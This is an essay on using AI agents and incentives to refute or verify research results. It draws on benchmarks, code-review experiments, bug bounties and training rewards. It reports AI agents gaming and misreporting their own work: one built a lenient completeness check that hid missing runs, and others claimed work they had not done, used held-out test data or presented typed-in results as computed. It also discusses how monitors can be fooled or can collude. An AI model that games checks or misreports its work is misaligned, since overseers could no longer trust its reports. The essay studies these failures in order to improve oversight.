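### Telling the agent to disprove

Asking an agent to check its own work is simpler than appointing a refuter. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, tested nine AI agents on 15 open research problems each. Each problem was a scientist's proposal for following up an existing paper, and the agent had to run the experiments and write the new paper. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review and improve its submission, for up to five rounds.

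The researchers inspected 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them the agent checked its work too leniently, for example by taking a limited check as proof that the whole task was complete. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from that program's list instead of the original plan, and the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A refuter told to show that the study was incomplete would have had more reason to check the plan.

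Agarwal's refuters are given the opposite instruction, to refute the candidate. The contrast suggests that the instruction may affect how lenient a checker is, but neither project compared the two instructions with everything else held equal. The lenient checkers were also reviewing their own work and could see hours of it, so the instruction may matter less than what the agent has already seen.

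### Hiding the author's reasoning

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, varied what the reviewer could see. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five *seeded errors*, faults planted on purpose to measure or reward checking, were then added to each. The same model reviewed each artefact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. Song scored the reviews by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.

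| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, artefact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session with the artefact alone beat a second review in the original session (adjusted p = 0.004). In the first of the three runs, the gap was 0.72 standard deviations of the paired differences. Song originally reported that the new session also beat a single review in the original session, but that difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26) after Song averaged all the runs and dropped one whose records could not be trusted. Agarwal's paper cites the original finding to support fresh contexts.

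A difference in language complicates even the remaining comparison. The artefacts, the answer key and the original-session reviews were in Korean, but the new-session reviews were in English. Working in English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have made correct findings harder for the scoring program to match. The safe conclusion is that a second review is better done in a new session than in the old one. It remains unclear whether a review in a new session is better than a single review in the old one.

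In one of Agarwal's cases, three agents read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A refuter that had not seen their work noticed the error. This fits the idea that a fresh reader avoids other agents' mistakes, but the refuter also ran on a stronger model, which may be the real reason it noticed.

### Asking for another round

Human reviewers often ask the author questions and then review the work again. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this on the same 30 artefacts. A reviewer examined the artefact in a new session and wrote follow-up questions. An agent in a separate session, given only the artefact and the questions, answered as the author. Another reviewer then read the exchange and looked for further errors.

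The second round raised recall from 53% to 61%, but findings that matched no seeded error rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per artefact. Average F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303, a drop of 0.59 standard deviations. (These scores are higher than in Song's earlier experiment because the scoring program had changed.) The second round found no new seeded error in half of the artefacts. Pooling two independent reviews did even worse, with an F1 of 0.263.

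Song argues that reviewers who have already found the easy errors invent new ones because the task calls for findings. Lubiana described much the same pressure after being paid to review good code. Some reviewers also strayed from the artefact. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings criticised the author's answers instead. Song told later reviewers not to do this, but unmatched findings fell only slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per artefact.

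The scoring somewhat exaggerates the damage from the extra round. It penalizes a correct finding that repeats an earlier one, and two rounds naturally produce more repeats. With repeats excluded, about 34% of findings from the single review matched a seeded error, against 26% after the extra round. Some unmatched findings may also have been real errors that nobody had planted. Song concludes that one round is best, but a reader who can easily discard bad objections might accept the extra noise for higher recall.

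Agarwal's later stages also add reviewers, but those reviewers all examine one specific claim. They can answer that the claim stands, whereas Song's second reviewer had to look for something new.

### Opening the code and the logs

The papers from *Into the Unknown* show how much an agent's ability to find faults depends on the material it can read. The judge, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, read each submission's paper, code and run logs and answered a fixed list of questions about its integrity. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on at least one question. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. Judging by their definitions, a reader with only the manuscript would have missed most of them.

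| Defect | Papers | What a reader needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and its code do not match | 90 | Code |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Result files and logs |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 | Logs and result files |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 | Usually code or logs |
| Comparisons or conclusions mislead | 21 | Sometimes the manuscript alone |
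| The paper misreports the results of the method it improves on | 15 | The earlier paper or the records |
| Results typed into the code appear as computed ones | 2 | Code |

At least 90 of the 114 papers therefore had a defect that could not be found from the manuscript alone. A careful reader might catch a few of the contradictory numbers where a paper was also inconsistent with itself, but not the rest. The agents knew these rules in advance from the task description, which required, for example, that every number trace to an entry in the logs.

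In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reread the judge's explanations for the same papers. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten repetitions with different random starting points, though the agent had run nine. A third described a model term that the final simulation never applied. Nothing in the text would prompt a reader to doubt these descriptions. An integrity failure can also be minor, since a result from nine repetitions is probably close to a result from ten.

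Access to the original agent's files helps only if the refuter is told how to use them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and found 53 results that the records did not support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a single run presented as an average. A refuter told only to check whether each number appears somewhere in the files would accept nearly all of the unsupported results. It has to find which run produced each number and check whether that is the run the paper describes.

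*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much access to code, logs and data helps an AI judge find failures. It compares two AI judges with human experts on 50 research runs. The judge with access found 80.7% of the kinds of failure the experts had identified, while a model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5%. Some of the difference is probably due to the first judge's detailed rubric and an automatic check that sent weak analyses back.

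An agent set to refute a result sometimes needs documents other than code and logs. In Agarwal's work on the C++ standard, several agents agreed that a passage was defective when its wording was deliberate. The explanation was in a list of changes between two revisions of a proposal, and an agent without that list could hardly have known the wording was intended.

### Using a different model

A refuter from another model family may catch some errors that copies of one model all miss. When Agarwal's agents examined libfuse, a library for building file systems, agents from the Claude family approved 19 proposed fixes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then found mistakes in three of those fixes and also found three bugs that the Claude agents had missed. This suggests that using another family can help, but a further Claude reviewer with a better brief might have caught some of the same mistakes.

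*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different model families on the same 30 artefacts and 150 seeded errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. This gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing families, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

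The best reviewer also depended on the material. Claude had a higher F1 score on the code it had written (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4), while GPT-5.4 scored much higher on the tutorials (42.1%, against 24.5% for Claude). Song did not test these differences for significance, and newer models have since replaced all the models involved.

Outside models also make mistakes. By an automatic count, about 9% of the outside reviewers' unmatched findings came from gaps in the models' knowledge. Most of these were objections that a feature or tool did not exist, when it was probably just unfamiliar to the reviewer.

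The choice of model can change a verdict even when the questions stay the same. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in *Into the Unknown*, which were written by nine agents. The agent that itself ran on GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of its 15 papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the papers to a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, with the same questions. It also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, which is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not favour its own model. However, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the total of 114 failures might have been considerably lower with a different judge.

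### Accepting only a test

Agarwal began requiring an executed test because of a failure during the first campaign on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. The campaign used more than 80 agents, and they endorsed a serious flaw that did not exist. Ten of them, including a senior agent acting as arbiter, were assigned to examine it, and all ten confirmed it. The supposed flaw depended on the software responding differently to two kinds of input. Another agent, starting fresh, compiled the software, ran three test cases and found that the responses were identical.

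The agents could have run that test at any time. Agarwal thinks they did not because a habit had carried over from reviewing the C++ standard, where agents mostly argue about what a text means. More refuters of the same kind would probably have started from the same wrong assumption about how the software behaved.

The opposite failure involved lcms2, a library that manages colour in images. Refuters unanimously rejected a real flaw because the smallest input that could trigger it seemed far too large for anyone to deliver. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to make the flaw matter, searched the possible inputs and found one more than 30,000 times smaller. Agarwal overruled the rejection, and the flaw is now in the public catalogue.

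A compulsory test for survivors does not prevent this second kind of mistake, because a candidate that refuters have rejected may never reach the test. The refuters had in effect claimed, without searching, that no practical input existed. Requiring the same standard of evidence from both sides would be fairer. Agarwal proposes an agent to reopen unanimous rejections but has not yet tried it.

Agarwal concludes from the two cases that agreement among agents should not by itself raise anyone's confidence. Two cases are too few to estimate how often unanimous agents are wrong, but they are a good reason to run a test whenever one is possible.

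The tests that agents write can also be wrong. One program that Agarwal's agents wrote to demonstrate a leak in wolfSSL, another encryption library, measured its own calculation instead of the library's behaviour, so it appeared to confirm the leak. Agarwal added a rule that a test must measure the behaviour of its target.

Some claims have no obvious test. Agarwal's agents could not run a passage in the C++ standard, so as a partial substitute they submitted 587 small programs to several compilers and looked for cases where the compilers disagreed. A disagreement shows that somebody has misread the standard or that the standard is unclear, and the agents then had to reread the text to decide which.

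### Novelty and drug targets

Agents can also be set to refute the claim that a result is new. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) presents a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in the theory of machine learning. For what the paper calls "adversarial novelty falsification", the agents are instructed to state each claim of novelty explicitly, test it against competing explanations, and send the work back for repair if it turns out not to be new.

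Such a refuter needs access to the literature more than access to code. One earlier paper with the same result refutes a claim of novelty, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for the claim, because the earlier result may be in another field under another name. Abdelmoneum and colleagues accept that their system cannot certify novelty or correctness and leave both to the researcher.

The developers also match the proof they demand to the wording of the claim. If a draft says that one thing causes another, the system requires an experiment that intervenes on the supposed cause. Their view on sharing context is similar to Agarwal's. When the agents working on theory and those running experiments shared too much too early, both groups tended to adopt the same framing and the same blind spots. This is the developers' impression from building the system, not the result of a controlled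 comparison. The system now keeps the two groups apart and lets them exchange results at fixed points.

Xing's *TRIAGE* applies the approach to drug discovery, where more than 90% of candidate drugs fail in clinical trials. Often the drug does what its designers intended, but the target (the molecule or process in the body that it acts on) turns out to be the wrong one. One agent nominates a target and two others challenge it. One challenger searches published evidence for reasons to doubt the target, and the other runs computer simulations of what happens when something disturbs it.

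The simulation is an executed test, but a weaker one than compiling and running OpenSSL, the software that the claim was about. A simulated cell is only a model of a real one, so a target could fail in the simulation because the simulation is wrong.

Xing evaluates the system on benchmarks that use the outcomes of past clinical trials. These benchmarks need the same caution as the leaked mathematics test, because a language model may have read the trials' results during training. A refuter that remembers that a drug failed can reject the drug's target without finding a flaw in the reasoning for choosing it. Trials that finished after the model's training would be a better test.

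## Rewarding refuters without rewarding false alarms

An incentive gives a refuter a reason to carry out its brief carefully, and what counts as an incentive depends on the refuter. People work for money and reputation. A model in training gets a *reward*, a number the training procedure calculates for each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that has finished training often has only its instructions. Agarwal's refuters, for example, were not rewarded for being right or penalized for being wrong.

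A badly designed reward can give a refuter no reason to look for errors, or a good reason to report errors it thinks are probably not real. Simple arithmetic shows when each happens.

### When checking pays

Suppose a sponsor pays a refuter an amount *B* for each error that the adjudicator upholds. Checking a result costs the refuter *c*, in time or computing. Let *p* be the chance that the result contains an error, and *q* the chance that the refuter finds an error that is there. If the adjudicator upholds every real error, a refuter who checks earns *B* with probability *pq*, so checking is worth the trouble only if

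**pqB > c**

A refuter might win $1,000 for finding an error, spend $40 on each check, and have a 60% chance of finding an error that is there. If 10% of results contain an error, the refuter expects $60 in prize money per check, a profit of $20. If researchers become more careful and only 5% of results contain an error, the expected prize money falls to $30 and the refuter loses $10 per check. Refuters therefore lose the motive to check when the work is good, and nobody would notice if it later got worse.

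The sponsor could raise the prize. To cover the refuter's costs, it would have to exceed $1,333 at an error rate of 5% and $66,667 at 0.1%. A flat fee would cover those costs at any error rate, but the refuter could collect it without looking for errors.

Another solution is for the sponsor to plant errors in another 5% of the results, without saying which, and pay for finding those too. The chance of an error is then back to 10% and the expected reward back to $60. Seeding a little under 2% would be just enough to cover the $40 cost of checking a result. This doesn't save money compared with a bigger prize, since the sponsor must spend at least $40 per result either way. But the sponsor chooses the seeding rate, whereas it rarely knows the real error rate and so can't tell how big the prize would need to be without seeding. Planted errors also let the sponsor spot refuters that keep missing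 them.

The planted errors must be about as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, the refuter will do just enough work to find them. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before anybody uses the results.

### Ann's till

The economist David Rahman worked out a general theory of such contracts. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) asks how to motivate a monitor when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. His 2010 working paper introduces the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check the till against the bills every night. If Ann pays a flat wage, Bob has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way.

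Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

In the formal version, a worker called Friday usually has orders to work, but the owner sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. A monitor called Robinson earns money only if his report matches Friday's orders. Suppose Friday has orders to work 90% of the time and monitoring costs Robinson 1. The owner pays 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a correct report of work and 1/0.1, or 10, for a correct report of shirking. Robinson earns 1 on average if he always guesses "work", and the same if he always guesses "shirk". If he monitors, he earns 2 on average and spends 1, so he nets the same as he would by guessing. Slightly higher payments would make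 monitoring better than guessing.

Unlike a bounty, this contract pays for a correct report that nothing is wrong, so Bob would go unpaid on most nights if he claimed a mismatch every night. But it pays him for agreeing with what Ann already knows, which is an important limitation for research. If a waiter stole from the till on a night when Ann had taken nothing, an honest Bob would report the mismatch and lose his wage. This doesn't happen in Rahman's model because the incentives keep the worker honest. In research, however, the unplanted errors are the ones that matter, so the sponsor needs an adjudicator for any objection that doesn't match a planted error.

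The contract also fails if the two employees collude. Rahman notes that Friday could tell Robinson what he had been ordered to do, and both could then avoid effort. Similarly, a refuting agent that can read a file's edit history could learn which errors someone planted.

Rahman argues that contracts of this kind are common. The Transportation Security Administration tests American airport inspectors by adding images of bombs to their X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the work it gives people to check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe checking AI-written papers as a version of the same problem, because an automated verifier is also a monitor that someone has to assess.

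### Forced errors on a blockchain

Blockchain designers encountered the effort condition in a pure form. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together without a central authority. Bitcoin's miners, who add new transactions to the record, should check that the transactions are valid but may be tempted to skip the work, a problem called the *verifier's dilemma*.

TrueBit is a system for moving heavy calculations off the blockchain. A "solver" does the calculation and submits only the answer, which "verifiers" can challenge. One honest verifier is enough to expose a wrong answer, but if solvers are nearly always right, verifiers earn almost nothing by checking. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) therefore describes forced errors. About once in a thousand tasks, at times verifiers cannot predict, the system makes the solver submit a wrong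 answer, and a verifier who reports it wins a large jackpot, so the incentive to check does not depend on genuine mistakes.

With the costs in the earlier example, a seeding rate of one in a thousand would require a jackpot of more than $66,667. Lowering the rate spoils fewer results but requires a bigger jackpot. A cap on the jackpot also limits how difficult a task can be, because verifiers will not check a calculation that costs them more than they can expect to win.

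*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes to drop the forced errors and the jackpots. Several chosen solvers would each have to submit an answer, so none could keep quiet and hope that the others were right. A dispute procedure would begin if the answers differed, and outsiders could still challenge them. This amounts to regeneration, and it suits a calculation with one correct answer that any honest solver will reach. In research, solvers who all misunderstood the question in the same way would agree, and no dispute would begin.

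### When filing an objection pays

A refuter who has found something suspicious must decide whether to report it. Let *r* be the chance that the adjudicator upholds the objection, and let *F* be a penalty for an objection that the adjudicator rejects. The refuter expects to gain *rB* and to lose (1 − *r*)*F*, so filing pays only if

**r > F / (B + F)**

If an upheld objection wins $1,000 and a rejected one carries no penalty, any guess is worth filing. With a $250 penalty, filing is worthwhile only if the objection has more than a 20% chance of being upheld. A $1,000 penalty raises that threshold to 50%. A sponsor can set the penalty according to how much trouble a false alarm causes. If rejecting a bad objection takes five minutes, a threshold of 20% may be fine.

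This assumes that writing the report costs nothing. If it costs *w*, the threshold becomes (F + w)/(B + F). With no penalty, someone who values the time it takes to write a report at $100 will file only if the chance of success exceeds 10%. But if a language model writes the report for $1, a chance just over 0.1% is enough. The labour of writing a convincing report used to give schemes without penalties some protection against false alarms, but they lost it when that labour became cheap.

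Heavy penalties can discourage honest refuters as well, so the penalty has to be smaller when the adjudicator is less reliable. If the adjudicator wrongly rejects one in five correct objections, a $1,000 penalty lowers the average value of a correct objection from $1,000 to $600. At an error rate of 10%, the expected reward for checking is then only $36, less than the $40 it costs, so the refuter stops looking. With a $250 penalty, a correct objection is worth $750 on average, and checking still pays.

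### Paying for errors in published papers

The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays people to check influential psychology papers. It started in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) and a plan to review 100 papers in four years. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer gets up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, with more for more serious errors. Authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

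The fee makes reviewers willing to take on a paper that may turn out to be sound, while the bonus rewards them for checking it properly. Malte Elson, who leads the programme, said in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that the organisers expect most published papers to contain at least some errors. If so, *p* is high and the bonus alone should be a strong motive, at least for finding minor errors, since serious ones may be much rarer.

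The payment scale as Nature describes it has no fine for mistaken objections, so by the filing condition every suspicion would be worth reporting. Concern for reputation probably deters mistaken objections instead, because the reviewers are experts and their reviews are public. The Red Team Challenge relied on similar restraints when it paid its critics a flat fee. But correct objections can also damage a reviewer's reputation. Many of the people with the necessary skills are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and Ian Hussey, one of the organisers, worries that casting doubt on a more senior researcher's work could harm their careers.

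Russ Poldrack of Stanford University carried out the first review, of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, and found only minor errors. Wessel then wrote a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data. By August 2024, authors had agreed to take part for only 17 of 134 selected papers. Few authors replied, and some no longer had the data. Authors who are confident in their work are presumably more likely to agree, so reviewers probably see fewer errors than they would in a random sample. The extra 250 francs for a clean paper is unlikely to persuade an author who fears a retraction.

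Elson's own example of why such a programme is needed is a 2010 paper on government debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate it for a class and discovered that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 intended countries. He found the error by regeneration, and nobody had offered a prize for it. Elson complains that the discovery depended on a student happening to choose that paper. A paid programme can decide which papers get checked, whatever method the checker then uses.

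### The curl bounty

From April 2019 to January 2026, the curl project ran a bug bounty with no penalty for reports that the maintainers rejected. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that the software has about 30 billion installations, so a security flaw in it can matter a great deal. The project paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,150 each.

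For years the maintainers confirmed more than 15% of reports, but in 2025 the share dropped below 5%. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post from that July, estimated that about a fifth of all submissions were "AI slop", meaning careless AI-written reports, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too. The filing condition predicts roughly this result when writing a report takes little effort and there is no penalty. Even a reporter with a 5% chance of success could expect nearly $60 per report, while the maintainers had to read and debunk 19 out of every 20 such reports.

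Stenberg tried penalties. LWN reports that he banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. He also made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Public shaming helped somewhat. A penalty only works if the refuter has something to lose, such as a deposit or an account with a good record. Stenberg considered charging for each submission but decided against it, because international payments are burdensome to administer and a fee would also keep out some people with real findings.

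He ended the bounty instead, which reduced *B* to zero. Stenberg wrote that the number of reports had fallen substantially by late February. In March, HackerOne, which hosts curl's reporting system, paused the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards for years. According to Agarwal, HackerOne said that AI had increased submissions beyond what people could sort through.

The reports then came back, although no money was offered. Stenberg noted in an email on March 13, 2026 that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward.

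| Reports to curl | Reward | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | About 15 to 16% |
| 45 reports from one AI scanner, November 2026 | No | 11% |

The spring figure comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes a post by Stenberg. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that careless reports had practically vanished since the spring, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent submissions. Many now came with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job.

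The end of the bounty should not get the credit for this improvement. When someone asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed. The bounty does not fully explain the earlier flood either, since HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The bounty was also not the only thing that changed, because the project moved to a different reporting system in February and back in March.

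Better tools did not remove the temptation to exaggerate. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that researchers practically never understate a problem. Finding a vulnerability still brings some prestige, much more than finding an ordinary bug. The post also announced that, because the maintainers were overloaded, curl would handle less serious reports in public from October 26 so that more people could share the work.

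In November the curl project received 45 reports at once from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. The maintainers had asked for the scan, and there was no bounty. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg classes five of the 45 as real vulnerabilities, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it reported.

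The scanner's precision was therefore 91% if an objection only has to identify a real defect, but 11% if the defect has to be a vulnerability, as the reports claimed. The 36 ordinary bugs are false refutations in one sense, because they were real but less serious than reported. The 11% figure is partly due to curl having recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A sponsor that pays for any defect will get a long list of small ones, while a sponsor that pays only for serious defects gives refuters a reason to call small ones serious. Paying according to the severity the adjudicator assigns, as ERROR does, reduces the problem but gives the adjudicator more work.

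### Rewarding a critic in training

Developers who train a model to find faults face the same trade-off but have more control over it, because they set the reward for every objection. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code.

Most of the training used seeded errors. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They had to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict their ratings, and its predictions were the critic's reward.

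McAleese and colleagues' reasons for planting bugs resemble the effort condition. Much unaltered code contains no serious fault, so a critic learns little from it. Raters also find it hard to judge a critique when they don't know what is wrong with the code, and they disagreed more in those cases. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had planted.

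The trained critic caught more of the planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug, and across the models McAleese and colleagues tested, those that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

OpenAI could adjust this balance without retraining. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was the critique's predicted rating plus a fixed bonus for each problem it listed. A bigger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real and more imaginary bugs. It works like a lower filing threshold, because an extra complaint raises the score as long as it lowers the predicted rating by less than the bonus. McAleese and colleagues did not know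 which bonus size would be best for improving the code that models write.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted the comments they thought were wrong produced critiques about as thorough as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs. The model did most of the searching, and the contractors checked whether the faults it found were real.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

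DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave this second job to another model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier reads a proof, lists any faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs.

At first, the verifier's reward was R_format multiplied by R_score. R_format was 1 if the answer had the required form and 0 otherwise. R_score was 1 minus the gap between the verifier's score and the mathematicians' score. The verifier therefore got the same reward for correctly accepting a proof as for correctly rejecting one, and a verifier that rejected every proof would get no reward on the sound ones.

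But the reward did not depend on the faults themselves. A verifier could give a bad proof the right low score, support the score with a fault that did not exist, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade a sample of the verifier's analyses and used the grades to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

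**R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta**

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the parts are multiplied, a zero for any of them wipes out the whole reward. If the answer has the right form and the meta-verifier judges correctly, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Verifier's answer | Reward without R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Score 0, real fault | 1 | 1 |
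| Fatally flawed | Score 0, invented fault | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Score 1, no fault | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Score 0, invented fault | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Score 1, no fault | 1 | 1 |

The training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back for validation, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured this improvement, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence. The quality figure measures whether the reported faults were real, but not how many real faults the verifier missed.

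The method depends on reported faults being easier to check than to find. Shao and colleagues argue that this is true of proofs, and they relied on it to label new training data. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier vote on any faults it reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were upheld, the proof got that score. If no fault was upheld in any analysis, the proof was labelled correct. These automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and checks found that they agreed well with experts' judgement.

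DeepSeek also gave the model that wrote the proofs a reason to look for faults in them. When assessing its own work, the model tended to call a proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find a flaw. The developers changed its reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. If the model writes a worthless proof, it can earn 0.24 by accurately describing the faults but earns nothing by calling the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model never gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for fixing it.

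### When the only incentive is an instruction

After training, a prize affects a model's behavior only if the operator includes it in the brief. The operator pays for the computing, so the operator must decide whether a check is worth its cost. The effort condition still applies, with *B* now standing for what the operator would lose if an error went unnoticed. The operator can plant errors to measure how many of them a deployed model misses, though this gives the model no incentive to look harder.

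The operator can state in the brief when the refuter should file an objection, for example only when it thinks the objection has at least an even chance of being upheld. To follow that instruction, the refuter has to estimate those chances well. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the confidence scores of AI verifiers are still too poorly calibrated to show when a human can skip the review.

An operator can also apply the threshold from outside. If adjudicators have upheld only 10% of a refuter's past objections of a certain kind, the operator can ignore further objections of that kind unless they come with an executed test. Stenberg could not do this reliably with reporters who opened new accounts, but an operator knows which model and brief produced every objection.

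## Turning objections into a verdict

Once the refuters have filed their objections, someone has to decide which ones are right and whether the result still holds. Some objections are easy to judge, while others are very hard.

### Objections anyone can rerun

The strongest objection is one that anybody can check by running it, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a recomputed number. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. Two mathematicians, Lander and Parkin, refuted this in 1966 with a single line:

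**27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵**

They needed a computer search to find those numbers, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them in a minute.

One counterexample refutes a claim about all cases but barely weakens a claim about an average. For example, one wrong answer doesn't refute a score of 90% on a mathematics test. A recomputed score of 89.8% would correct the published figure without changing the conclusion.

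The adjudicator has to check the test as well as its output. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Rerunning its code would presumably have produced much the same failures. With the leaked mathematics test, an adjudicator could check the test by giving the original and the reworded questions to a second model that had never seen the answers. If the second model scores the same on both versions, the rewording has not made the questions harder, and the first model's drop from 90% to 70% is good evidence of a leak.

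In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that software is unusually easy to check because running a program shows whether it works, whereas reanalysing existing data usually can't rule out rival explanations without a new experiment. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible choices. The first agent found that an extra 10 units of vitamin D in the blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found practically no difference (p = 0.855). Rerunning either analysis would reproduce its result without showing which one is right.

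An adjudicator can still reach a more informative verdict than a draw. The second agent reported its estimate per unit of vitamin D. Converted to the first agent's scale of 10 units, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis failed to find a link, but it was too imprecise to contradict the first agent's result or to show that no link exists.

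### Counting objections

When refuters disagree and no test can settle the matter, the simplest procedure is to count the objections. Suppose five refuters examine every result. Each catches 50% of flawed results and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

If one objection is enough to reject a result, a flawed result passes only when all five refuters miss the flaw. The chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the rule rejects 97% of flawed results. But a sound result passes only when none of the five objects. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the rule also rejects 41% of sound results. If at least three refuters must object, the rule rejects 50% of flawed results and only 0.9% of sound ones.

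Suppose each objection goes to an adjudicator who upholds 95% of true objections and 10% of false ones. The chance that a given refuter produces an upheld objection is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for a flawed result and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a sound one. If one upheld objection is enough to reject a result, the procedure catches 96% of flawed results and wrongly rejects 4.9% of sound ones. It catches nearly as many flawed results as the any-objection rule and rejects about an eighth as many sound ones.

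In a batch of 100 results, 20 of them flawed, the any-objection rule would reject about 52 results, 33 of them sound. With the adjudicator, it would reject about 23, including four sound ones. The adjudicator would have to read about 90 objections, 40 of them false.

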